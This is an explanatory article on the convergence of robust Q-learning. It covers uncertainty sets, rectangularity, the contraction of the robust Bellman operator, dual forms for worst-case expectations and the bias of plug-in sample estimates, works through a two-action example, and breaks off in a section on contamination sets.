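# Convergence of robust Q-learning to the best worst-case policy, and what the guarantees promise

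## What does robust Q-learning try to learn?

Robust Q-learning is a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. Ordinary Q-learning, which dates from 1989, learns the best way of acting in the environment that supplies its experience. Robust Q-learning also draws its experience from a single environment, but it tries to learn the way of acting whose worst performance across a set of similar environments is as good as possible. Convergence means that the learner's estimates approach the correct worst-case values as experience accumulates.

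Robustness matters because training conditions rarely match the conditions of use. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, name two common sources of mismatch. A simulator usually leaves out part of the real environment, and nobody knows exactly which part. The environment can also change. A company may build a recommendation engine on browsing data from one market and then run it in another, and a robot that learned to walk on one terrain may fall over on slightly different ground. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, starts from the problem that people estimate the probabilities in their models from historical data and commonly ignore the statistical error in those estimates. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the optimal solution may be very sensitive to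 these probabilities, so even small errors could have large effects.

### States, rewards and the Q table

The underlying model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s. The learner picks an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a, not on anything earlier. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k.

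A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its value at a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from starting there and following the rule. The Q value of a pair (s, a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. With finitely many states and actions, these values fit in a table with one entry per pair. If the table is correct, choosing the action with the largest entry in each state gives an optimal policy.

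Q-learning fills in the table from experience. After each step the learner changes a single entry, the one for the state and action it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max_b Q(s′, b))

The target, in the last brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The learner estimates the next state's value as the largest entry currently in the table for that state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the target.

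The method is model-free, meaning that this update uses no transition probabilities and the learner never estimates or stores them. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, point out that a Q table needs one number per state-action pair, whereas a table of transition probabilities needs one number per pair and next state. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 numbers against 10 million. But Liu and colleagues concede that methods which estimate the model first often need fewer samples and are easier to analyse.

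### A decision with two actions

A small example shows the difference between the ordinary and the robust goal. Let γ = 0.9. In the starting state, the learner chooses between a risky action and a safe one, and neither gives an immediate reward. The risky action leads to a good state with value 10 with probability 0.9, and to a bad state with value 0 with probability 0.1. The safe action always leads to a middling state with value 8. (These values arise, for example, if the reward at every step is 1 in the good state, 0.8 in the middling state and 0 in the bad state, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.) For simplicity, suppose the learner already knows the values of these three states, so it has only two table entries left to learn.

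Their correct values are

- risky: 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 8.1
- safe: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

so ordinary Q-learning ends up with the risky action. The update gets there by averaging. Suppose the risky entry already stands at 8.1 and the step size is 0.1. If the next try leads to the good state, the target is 9 and the entry rises to 8.19. If it leads to the bad state, the target is 0 and the entry drops to 7.29. Nine rises of 0.09 balance one fall of 0.81, and on average the entry stays where it should.

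Now suppose that, at the time of use, 0.2 of probability has moved from the good state to the bad one. The risky action then reaches the good state with probability 0.7, and its value falls to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The safe action is still worth 7.2, so it is now the better choice. A shift of 0.1 would have made the two actions equal in value. A learner trained under the original probabilities cannot detect the shift, because all its training samples came from an environment in which the risky action was better.

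### From one environment to a set

Robust Q-learning accounts for the possibility of such a shift in its objective. The nominal model, P0, consists of the transition probabilities that generate the training samples. The user specifies an uncertainty set around P0 (called an ambiguity set in some papers), which contains the transition models the policy should be ready for. The radius ρ, often written δ or σ, fixes the size of the set in a stated distance. In the example, only the risky transition is uncertain, and the set contains every model that moves at most 0.2 of probability away from the nominal one.

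The radius means nothing without the distance. Here are four common ways of measuring how far a distribution p lies from the nominal p0, with the radius at which each lets the probability of the good state fall from 0.9 to exactly 0.7:

| Measure | Definition | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the sum of the absolute differences between p and p0 | 0.2 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | sum of p ln(p / p0) | about 0.154 |
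| χ² divergence | sum of (p − p0)² / p0 | about 0.444 |
| R-contamination | the share R of the probability that may go to any state at all | about 0.222 |

Liu and colleagues use KL divergence and let the rewards vary as well as the transitions, whereas the example keeps rewards fixed. Wang and Zou use R-contamination. They observe that, for the same R, their set lies inside the total variation ball, so its worst case is milder. With R = 0.2, the good state keeps a probability of 0.72. Wang and Zou call the total variation set the less conservative one, which looks like a slip. The set can also be a finite list of models instead of a ball, as in *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024). In the example, a list of just the nominal model and the shifted one would give the same worst case.

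The robust value of a policy is the lowest expected discounted reward that it earns over all models in the set. An optimal robust policy has the highest possible robust value. Iyengar describes this as a contest in which the decision maker first commits to a policy, and an adversary who sees it then picks the model in the set that is worst for that policy. In the example, the adversary can lower the risky policy's value to 6.3 but cannot lower the safe policy's, so the safe policy is optimal, with a robust value of 7.2. It earns 0.9 less than the risky policy under the nominal model and 0.9 more under the worst one.

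Nearly all the algorithms in this field assume a rectangular set, in which the adversary picks the worst distribution for each state-action pair independently of its choices at other pairs. Formally, the set is the Cartesian product of one small set per pair. The example satisfies this trivially because it has only one uncertain transition. Suppose the example had a second risky action, and that wet weather spoiled the first and dry weather the second. No single day would spoil both, but a rectangular set would still allow it because it can't represent the two transitions' shared dependence on the weather.

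Iyengar calls rectangularity "a sort of independence assumption" and says it is not always appropriate, although he finds that its effects are not serious when the decision maker keeps to stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step. Researchers accept it because the alternatives are hard to compute with. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) notes that for arbitrary uncertainty sets, even computing the robust value of a given policy is intractable. It also defines a looser condition, s-rectangularity, under which the adversary chooses separately for each state but may have to link its choices across the actions in that state. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), these two kinds of set are, in full generality, the only ones for which the robust problem can be solved by solving a fixed-point equation.

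For a set that is rectangular over state-action pairs, the fixed-point equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the minimum, over all p in the set for (s, a), of the expected value of max_b Q(s′, b) when s′ follows p)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward. It differs from the equation behind ordinary Q-learning only in the minimum. Its solution is the optimal robust Q table, and this table is what robust Q-learning tries to learn. In the example its two entries are 6.3 and 7.2. When the set is known exactly, repeated application of the right-hand side converges to the table.

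The user supplies the radius and the distance measure that define the set, but the learner has only samples from the nominal model at its centre. It must use these samples to estimate what would happen in the worst environment in the set. In the example, the risky action leads to the good state nine times out of ten under the nominal model. Plain averaging would value the action at 8.1, but the learner should arrive at the worst-case value, 6.3.

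### Three kinds of evidence

Claims that an algorithm achieves this come in three sorts, and they differ in strength.

A limit theorem describes what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves the one that all later ones are modeled on: the ordinary algorithm's table converges to the correct one with probability one, under certain conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state-action pair, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. The steps are then large enough in total to undo any bad starting guess and shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. The learner must also keep its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each pair. Watkins had already shown that the method may fail to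 converge correctly with other representations.

A finite-sample bound gives the number of samples that is enough for every entry of the table to be within a chosen accuracy ε of its correct value, with a chosen probability. This number normally depends on features of the problem, such as γ and how often the learner visits its least visited state-action pair.

An observed result is what happened when someone ran the algorithm. For example, Wang and Zou trained robust and ordinary Q-learning on disturbed versions of FrozenLake and CartPole, two small standard test problems, then tested the learned policies on the undisturbed versions. The robust learner earned more reward overall. Such results need no assumptions about step sizes or infinite visits, but they cover only the problems, disturbances and settings tested.

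The two-action problem shows how much the first two sorts of guarantee differ. The correct robust entries, 6.3 and 7.2, differ by 0.9, so the learner picks the safe action whenever both of its estimates are off by less than 0.45. A limit theorem implies that, with probability one, both errors eventually stay below 0.45 permanently, and the learner's policy is then correct. The theorem gives no limit on the number of updates this takes, which could be a hundred or ten billion. A finite-sample bound with ε below 0.45 does give a number, though it may be very pessimistic and some probability of failure remains.

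Liu and colleagues were the first to claim convergence for a model-free method whose uncertainty set is a divergence ball. They describe their algorithm as the first model-free one for the problem, which is true only if the problem is limited to sets of this type. A year earlier, Wang and Zou had published a model-free robust Q-learning algorithm for R-contamination sets, with a limit theorem, a finite-sample bound and experiments. They also discuss a 2017 method by Roy and co-authors that is proven to converge only under a strict condition on the discount factor. KL-divergence balls are harder to handle than contamination sets, and Liu and colleagues needed a simulator that returns as many samples as the learner requests for any state and action.

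The paper proves a limit theorem. Its abstract says the algorithm "asymptotically converges to optimal worst-case policy", and the theorem concerns the Q-table as the number of updates tends to infinity. The paper lists finite-sample guarantees among the open problems and says that obtaining one would probably require a completely different line of analysis.

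## Why does robust value iteration converge when the model is known?

The convergence theorems for robust Q-learning build on an older result about planning, where the user knows the nominal model as well as the uncertainty set and needs no samples. Robust value iteration solves the planning problem by starting from any table and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation. A learning algorithm makes a noisy version of the same update.

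The right-hand side, treated as a rule that turns one table into another, is the robust Bellman operator T:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min_p Σ_s′ p(s′) max_b Q(s′, b)

As before, the minimum is over the set for (s, a). One sweep means one application of T to every entry of the table.

### Each sweep shrinks the error

If the largest absolute difference between matching entries of two tables, Q and Q′, is d, then after one sweep of each it is at most γd. An operator with this property is called a γ-contraction in the largest-entry norm. Iyengar proved this property for tables of state values, and Wang, Si and colleagues state it for Q tables with KL sets in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023). The proof starts from the innermost part of the formula and works outwards.

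1. Let v(s′) be the largest entry of Q in state s′, and v′(s′) the largest entry of Q′. No entry differs by more than d, so v(s′) and v′(s′) differ by at most d.
2. For any fixed distribution p, the expectations of v and v′ also differ by at most d, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them.
3. Let p′ be the worst distribution for v′. The adversary could use p′ against v too, and the result would be at most d above the worst case for v′. The true worst case for v is no higher than that. Swapping the two tables gives the same limit in the other direction, so the two worst cases differ by at most d.
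4. The reward is the same in both tables and cancels. Multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γd.

Only the third step adds to the proof for ordinary value iteration, and it works for a set of any shape. If the set has no exact worst distribution because it doesn't include its boundary, the proof can use a distribution arbitrarily close to the worst case, as Iyengar's does. In the two-action example, lowering the good state's value by 1, from 10 to 9, lowers the risky entry by 0.63, from 6.3 to 5.67, which is within the permitted 0.9.

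The contraction property implies that T has exactly one fixed point. If there were two, a sweep would leave the distance d between them as it was, but it would also have to bring that distance down to γd or less, and only d = 0 satisfies both. To see that a fixed point exists, suppose the first sweep changes the table by at most c. The next sweeps change it by at most γc, γ²c and so on. These changes have a finite sum, so the tables settle on a limit, and a further sweep leaves the limit unchanged. Call it Q*. Since each sweep leaves Q* where it is and brings every other table closer to it,

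largest error after k sweeps ≤ γ^k × largest error at the start.

Suppose value iteration must also compute the values of the good, middling and bad states from their rewards (1, 0.8 and 0 per step), starting from a table of zeros. After k sweeps the good state's value is 10 × (1 − 0.9^k), which is 6.51 after 10 sweeps and 9.95 after 50. Its error is exactly 10 × 0.9^k, so the general bound cannot be improved. Getting every entry within 0.1 of its true value takes 44 sweeps, but the table already ranks the two actions correctly after the second sweep, with 0.63 for the risky action and 0.72 for the safe one, although both values are still far too small.

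Q* is unknown during the computation, so the user has to judge the remaining error from the last change. If the last sweep changed the table by at most c, all later changes add up to at most γc / (1 − γ), which also bounds the remaining error. Iyengar's algorithm stops on a rule of this kind. Nilim and El Ghaoui's short companion paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also allows for errors in computing the worst-case expectations. If each expectation is off by at most δ, each sweep adds an error of up to γδ, but later sweeps shrink the earlier errors, so the total stays below γδ / (1 − γ) in the long run. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 9δ, so a persistent error of 0.1 in one direction can move the final table by 0.9.

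Iyengar's computations fit the theory closely. He solved random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, using χ² sets, and stopped when a sweep changed the values by less than one millionth. If the values start at zero, the first sweep can change each by at most 10, the largest reward, and contraction then brings the change below one millionth within 153 more sweeps. On average, robust value iteration took 151 to 153 sweeps and ordinary value iteration took 153 to 154. Each robust sweep took nearly twice as long as an ordinary one, and the slowdown grew with the size of the problem. At 2,000 states, the robust computation took 650 seconds and the ordinary one took 136. Iyengar called these results preliminary and said his code still needed optimizing.

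### Why the limit is the right number

The contraction proof does not depend on which next-state distributions can occur together at different state-action pairs. For any set of models, a user could list the next-state distributions that it allows at each pair, run value iteration with these lists, and get a unique limit. Showing that this limit is the robust value of some policy requires a separate argument. Iyengar complained that a 2002 report by Nilim and El Ghaoui used the recursion without showing that its solution was the robust value. Their later paper states this result as a theorem.

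Let V*(s) be the largest entry of Q* in state s. For every pair (s, a), the adversary picks a distribution that attains the minimum in the fixed-point equation. Because the set is rectangular, the adversary can make all these choices at once, so together they form a single model p̄ in the set.

The minimum in the equation equals the expectation under p̄. Q* therefore satisfies the non-robust equation for p̄, so it is the optimal table for that model. Under p̄, no policy has a value above V*, even if it randomizes or uses the whole past. Hence no policy has a robust value above V*.

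The greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest entry of Q* in each state, reaches this ceiling. Under any model in the set, the expected V* of the next state is at least as high as under the worst distribution, so following the greedy policy for one step and then collecting V* yields at least V*. The same holds for n steps, after which the V* collected has a weight of γ^n, which goes to zero as n grows. The greedy policy therefore earns at least V* under every model in the set.

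In the example, p̄ is the model in which the risky action reaches the good state with probability 0.7. Ordinary Q-learning would learn the entries 6.3 and 7.2 if we could run it in this model. The greedy policy is also optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this uniform optimality and distinguishes it from optimality for one given starting distribution.

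Nilim and El Ghaoui express the result as perfect duality, which means that the value is the same whether the decision maker or the adversary commits first. They also find that, for discounted problems without an end, the value is the same whether the adversary must stick to one model or may change it at every step. Iyengar agrees as long as the decision maker uses a stationary policy, but he adds that such a policy is not optimal against an adversary who must stick to one model. That remark seems to be wrong by the worst-case criterion. A policy with memory could adapt to a milder model and earn more, but it would still earn no more than V* under p̄, a model that the adversary can stick to.

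With a fixed number of steps, the two kinds of adversary are not equivalent, because the worst distribution may depend on how many steps remain. Nilim and El Ghaoui say that the game with fixed transitions "seems to be hard to solve", and they solve the game with changing transitions as a cautious approximation. With discounting, the gap between the values of the two games shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

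Iyengar gives an example in which rectangularity fails. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green, in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball, first announces only whether it is green, and reveals its color later. A bet pays 1 if the ball is red, so the chance of winning is 1/3 for every possible mixture. Dynamic programming instead works backwards, finding the worst case at each stage separately. At the later stage, given that the ball is not green, the worst case is that all 60 others are blue, which leaves red a chance of 1/3. At the earlier stage, the worst case is that all 60 are green, which leaves a 1/3 chance that the ball is not green. The recursion multiplies these to get 1/9, a chance of winning that no single urn produces.

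Value iteration on any set that is not rectangular treats the state-action pairs as independent. This enlarges the set, so the limit is at or below the true robust value. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), which restates the central hardness theorem, it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case value of a given stationary policy exceeds a given number, even when the set is a convex polyhedron. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute that value in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of digits required.

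The difficulty comes from the adversary. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a hard instance in which the decision maker has only one action, but the adversary must satisfy many linear constraints that link its choices across states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that an optimal policy for a general uncertainty set may also have to depend on the past, and a Q table cannot store such a policy.

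One well-known compromise, r-rectangularity, makes every transition distribution a mixture of a few shared factors, which the adversary chooses independently. The same paper shows that dynamic programming works for these sets if the reward does not depend on the next state. It also shows that in that case a rectangular set gives the same values, so r-rectangularity offers little advantage.

### Computing the worst case

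Each sweep computes a minimum for every state-action pair, usually over infinitely many distributions. For the common uncertainty sets, this minimum has a dual form, which is a maximum over a single number with every expectation taken under the nominal model. The dual form saves computing time when the model is known, and it matters even more to a learner, whose samples all come from the nominal model.

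Let v be the value of the next state, and let E₀ and Var₀ denote expectation and variance under the nominal model. For the risky action, E₀[v] = 9. The worst-case expectations below are before discounting.

With a total variation set of radius ρ, the adversary moves ρ of probability from the best next states to the worst. At a radius of 0.2, the expectation falls from 9 to 7. The dual form caps the values at a level α:

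max over α of { E₀[min(v, α)] − ρ (α − min v) }

where α lies between the smallest and the largest value. For the risky action the expression is 0.9α − 0.2α = 0.7α, and it peaks at 7 when α = 10. A lower cap is needed when the best state holds less than ρ of probability, because the adversary must then take the rest from the next-best state. Iyengar derives this form for the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation. In the 2004 revision of his report, the printed statement of the result leaves the cap out of the expectation, which would make the worst case equal to the nominal one. The last line of his proof has it right.

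A contamination set needs no maximization, because the adversary simply sends the share R to the worst state:

(1 − R) E₀[v] + R min v

With R = 0.2 the result is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2. In both this formula and the one for total variation, min v is the lowest value of any state, including states that the nominal model never reaches from this pair. In a χ² or KL set, the adversary cannot put probability on those states, because doing so would make the divergence infinite.

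For a χ² set of radius ρ, Iyengar's dual form subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean:

max over α of { E₀[min(v, α)] − √(ρ Var₀[min(v, α)]) }

At α = 10, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. The square root of the radius, 0.25, is 0.5, so the worst case is 9 − 0.5 × 3 = 7.5. Lower caps give smaller values.

For a KL set the dual form is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ ln E₀[e^(−v/λ)] − λρ }

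The adversary reweights each next state by e^(−v/λ), so states with low values gain probability. To lower the good state's probability to 0.75, it needs a radius of 0.75 ln(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1), or about 0.092. The best λ is then 10 / ln 3, about 9.10. The expectation inside the logarithm is 0.9/3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the whole expression equals 9.10 × (0.916 − 0.092) = 7.5. Every other λ gives a lower result. For example, λ = 5 gives 7.07 and λ = 20 gives 6.90. A badly chosen λ therefore gives too low a worst-case value for the action, provided the expectation is exact. Once the radius reaches ln 10, about 2.30, the adversary can move all the probability to the bad state, and the worst-case value is 0.

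| Uncertainty set | Radius | Worst-case expectation | Risky entry (× 0.9) | Lead of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 7 | 6.30 | 0.90 |
| Contamination | 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.48 | 0.72 |
| χ² | 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 0.45 |
| KL | about 0.092 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 0.45 |

Some papers halve the χ² divergence, and anyone who copies a radius from one paper to another has to check for this. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the Cressie–Read family of divergences, whose member for k = 2 is half the χ² divergence defined here. Their radius for the set above would be 0.125. Their dual form also looks different:

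max over η of { η − √((1 + 2ρ) E₀[(η − v)₊²]) }

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For the risky action the best η is 15, and the expression is 15 − √(1.25 × 45) = 7.5 again. The convention can change the decision. With a radius of 0.1 and the full divergence, the risky entry is 7.25 and the risky action wins. With the same radius and the halved divergence, the entry is 6.89 and the safe action wins.

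These computations take little time. Iyengar solves the total variation and χ² problems in time proportional to |S| log |S|, where |S| is the number of states, mostly by sorting the values. For KL sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui find the single dual variable by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. They conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", but Iyengar's run times suggest that it adds somewhat more computation than that.

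### From an accurate table to a good policy

A user who stops after finitely many sweeps has a table Q̂ that is close to Q* but not equal to it, and acts greedily on Q̂. Suppose that no entry is off by more than ε. Let a be the action that looks best in state s, and a* the one that really is best. In the worst case, Q̂ overstates a by ε and understates a* by ε. Since a still looks at least as good as a*, its true entry satisfies

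Q*(s, a) ≥ V*(s) − 2ε

A single wrong choice therefore costs at most 2ε if the decision maker acts optimally afterwards. The greedy policy, however, may make a similar mistake at every later step. Let L be its largest loss of robust value over all states. The loss at any state is at most 2ε now plus a discounted future loss. By the third step of the contraction proof, the worst-case expectations of two value functions that differ by at most L also differ by at most L, so the future part is at most γL. Hence L ≤ 2ε + γL, which gives

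L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, a policy based on a table that is accurate to within 0.1 loses at most 2 from the best possible value of 10, and the loss can be exactly 2. Suppose the good state had two actions that both stay there, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0.8. Their correct entries are 10 and 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Errors of 0.1 in opposite directions make both entries 9.9. If the policy breaks the tie by choosing the second action, it earns 0.8 per step forever, for a total value of 8.

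When the model is known, running more sweeps is enough to reduce the error. Starting from a table of zeros, 73 sweeps bring the table error to 0.005 and the possible policy loss to 0.1. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, run the same iteration on a model estimated from samples. The condition in their theorem comes to 96 sweeps for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The number of sweeps grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks, so it rarely limits such a method.

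The loss can also be zero well before the table is exact. A state's action gap is the difference between its best and second-best entries in Q*. If ε is less than half the smallest action gap in any state, the errors can't make a worse action look best, so the greedy policy is optimal. If several actions tie for best, the greedy policy can choose any of them, and the gap is measured to the best of the other actions. In the two-action problem, the gap is the lead of the safe action, and half that lead gives the accuracy of 0.45 for the total variation set. With the χ² or KL set, the gap is only 0.45, so the table has to be accurate to better than 0.225.

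The user doesn't know the gap in advance, because it depends on the table that the algorithm is computing. The gap can also be arbitrarily small. If the adversary in the example could move 0.101 of probability instead of 0.2, the gap would be only 0.009 and the required accuracy 0.0045. A mistake there would lose only 0.009 because the decision comes up once, but small losses add up in a state that the policy keeps returning to.

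If the error in Q̂ is at most ε and the best entry in every state exceeds the others by more than 2ε, the greedy policy is guaranteed to be optimal. The stopping rule of robust value iteration provides such an ε, so a user can check this condition after the algorithm stops.

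## Why does sampling break the usual convergence proof, and when does it not?

A learner that has only samples cannot carry out a sweep, because each update contains an expectation under transition probabilities that it doesn't know. Ordinary Q-learning replaces the expectation with an estimate from a single observed next state. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof relies on a construction that works only for Q-learning. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) instead derive the result from general theorems about stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy evaluations. These theorems give conditions under which an update converges, so we can check whether a robust update meets them.

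### The conditions for ordinary Q-learning

Let T be the ordinary Bellman operator for the moment, without the minimum over models. The Q-learning update is then

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [(TQ)(s, a) + w]

where the noise w is the difference between the sampled target and its expectation. If there are finitely many states and actions, the table converges to the fixed point of T with probability one under five conditions:

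1. T is a contraction in the largest-entry norm.
2. Given everything that happened before the sample, w has mean zero. In other words, the target is an unbiased estimate of the exact update.
3. The variance of w is at most a constant times (1 + the largest error in the table)².
4. The learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
5. For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity and their squares add up to a finite number.

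Tsitsiklis states the zero-mean condition separately. Jaakkola and colleagues combine it with the first condition by requiring the average target's distance from the solution to be at most γ times the current table's distance.

Older theorems did not cover this case. Their proofs usually show that a smooth measure of the total error, such as the sum of squares, falls on average. But the Bellman operator is guaranteed to shrink only the largest error, so the sum of squares can rise. Suppose ten states with correct values all lead to an eleventh whose value is off by 1. At γ = 0.9, one sweep gives each of the ten an error of 0.9, which raises the sum of squares from 1 to at least 8.1.

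The proof by Jaakkola and colleagues splits the error of each entry into two parts. The first part collects the noise. Each update multiplies it by 1 − α and adds αw. The second part starts at the initial error and moves, with the same step size, towards the error of the average target. Suppose the first part has fallen to at most η in every entry, and the second is at most d. The table is then off by at most d + η, so by contraction the average target is off by at most γ(d + η). The second part of every entry therefore falls to about γ(d + η) or less. Repeating the argument with this bound in place of d brings the second part down to about γη / (1 − γ). Since η can be as small as we like, the error goes to zero. Tsitsiklis similarly starts with a box around the solution that contains the table, and shows that the table eventually enters a smaller box and stays there.

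The risky action from the running example shows why the step sizes need both conditions. Its ordinary target, either 9 or 0, has a mean of 8.1 and a standard deviation of 2.7. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the entry is the plain average of all targets so far. Its standard deviation after n tries is 2.7/√n, which is 0.027 after 10,000 tries. If the step size stays at 0.1, the sum of the squares is infinite, and the entry keeps fluctuating around 8.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.62. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast for their sum to be infinite, and the fraction of the starting error that remains, (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, never falls below 1/2.

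The variance condition stops single extreme targets from undoing the averaging. It lets the variance limit grow with the error because the targets contain table entries, so larger errors make the targets noisier. The noise dies out only if the table stays bounded, but the noise itself might make the entries grow without bound. Tsitsiklis therefore proves boundedness first, as a separate theorem. The proof is easy when rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value and no initial entry exceeds 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, no target can exceed that bound either, because 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ).

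Infinitely many visits are necessary because an entry that the learner stops updating keeps its error, which spreads to other entries through their targets. The learner may use its past experience to choose which entry to update. Tsitsiklis points out that Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly ruled this out by treating the step sizes as fixed in advance. His theorem allows it, provided the learner chooses before it sees the noise in the next sample.

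The zero-mean condition determines which table the updates converge to, because averaging removes fluctuations around the mean target but not any error in the mean itself.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too optimistic

From here on, T is again the robust Bellman operator, which the previous section showed is a contraction. The conditions on visits and step sizes concern only the learner's behavior, and bounded rewards keep the variance bounded. The second condition is hard to meet because the learner needs a random target whose mean is the worst-case expectation, but all its samples come from the nominal model.

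The obvious candidate is the plug-in estimate: treat the observed samples as if they were the whole nominal distribution and compute the worst case around them. With a single sample s′, all the probability sits on s′. In a χ² or KL set, the adversary cannot put probability on a state that the center of the set never reaches, so here it can't move any probability at all. The worst case is simply the value v(s′), whatever the radius. The dual forms give the same answer. In the χ² form, the variance of a single observation is zero, so nothing is subtracted from the mean. In the KL form, the expression becomes v(s′) − λρ, which is largest at λ = 0. The target is therefore

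r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)

which is the target of ordinary Q-learning. A learner that follows this recipe runs the non-robust algorithm, and the radius has no effect on it.

Two samples per update help a little. Take the χ² set of radius 0.25, for which the true worst-case expectation is 7.5 before discounting. The learner sees the good state twice with probability 0.81, and its estimate is then 10. It sees the bad state twice with probability 0.01 and estimates 0. With probability 0.18 it sees one of each. The observed distribution is then half and half, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and the estimate is 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The average estimate is

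0.81 × 10 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 8.55

which is far above 7.5. The table below extends the calculation to larger batches. The safe action's entry is 7.2 throughout.

| Samples per update | Average estimate | Limit of the risky entry | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.10 | risky |
| 2 | 8.55 | 7.70 | risky |
| 4 | 8.24 | 7.42 | risky |
| 8 | 7.95 | 7.16 | safe |
| exact expectation | 7.5 | 6.75 | safe |

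The smallest batch with which the learner ends up choosing the safe action is eight samples, and its estimate is then still 0.45 too high on average. For large batches of n samples, the estimate is too high by roughly 2/n on average, or about 0.02 with 100 samples per update.

More updates don't help, because every update has the same bias. The stochastic approximation theorem applies to the plug-in algorithm. For each possible batch of samples, the plug-in update is a γ-contraction, by the same proof as before, and so is the average over all batches. The table therefore converges with probability one to the fixed point of this averaged operator, which is the wrong table. The estimates can settle on values that are too high without diverging or oscillating, so a user who watches the table will see no sign of the error.

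The direction of the bias follows from convexity. Let φ(p) be the worst-case expectation of v over the set centered at p. Take two possible centers, p₁ and p₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the worst distributions around them. For total variation, KL and χ² balls, the mixture halfway between q₁ and q₂ is still within the radius of the point halfway between p₁ and p₂. An adversary at the midpoint can therefore choose this mixture, or something worse, and so

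φ((p₁ + p₂)/2) ≤ (φ(p₁) + φ(p₂))/2

The same holds for mixtures in other proportions, which makes φ a convex function of the center. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function over random inputs is at least its value at the average input. Here the random input is the observed distribution p̂, whose average is the nominal distribution p0, so

E[φ(p̂)] ≥ φ(p0)

On average, the plug-in estimate is never below the true worst case. For example, with a single sample from the risky action, the estimate is 10 if the sample is the good state and 0 if it is the bad state. These average to 5, but the true worst case for the half-and-half distribution is 2.5. The estimate is too high because a small batch hides the spread of outcomes that the adversary uses to lower the value.

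The safe action has no such bias, because its next state is always the same and one sample reveals the whole distribution. So the error raises the entries of exactly the actions whose outcomes vary, the ones robustness was supposed to protect against. The error can also build up in a longer problem. If each worst-case expectation is too high by at most δ on average, then by the error bound for value iteration, the final table can be too high by up to 9δ at γ = 0.9.

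The bias is smaller for a total variation set, because the adversary can move probability to the worst state even if the learner didn't sample it. With one sample s′, the estimate is (1 − ρ) v(s′) + ρ min v, which has mean (1 − ρ) E₀[v] + ρ min v. This mean is exactly the worst case for a contamination set with R = ρ, so a one-sample learner that uses the total variation set solves the milder contamination problem instead. With a radius of 0.2, the risky action gets 7.2 on average instead of the correct 7.

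Later algorithms correct the bias by combining batches of different sizes from a simulator, or avoid it by keeping extra running estimates alongside the Q table. Much simpler updates work for three kinds of uncertainty set.

### Contamination sets

The worst case for a contamination set, (1 − R) E₀[v] + R min v, is linear in the nominal distribution. For a linear function, Jensen's inequality holds with equality, so one sample is enough for an unbiased estimate. The algorithm of Wang and Zou uses this. For rewards, its update is

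Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ(1 − R) max_b Q(s′, b) + γR min_x max_b Q(x, b)]

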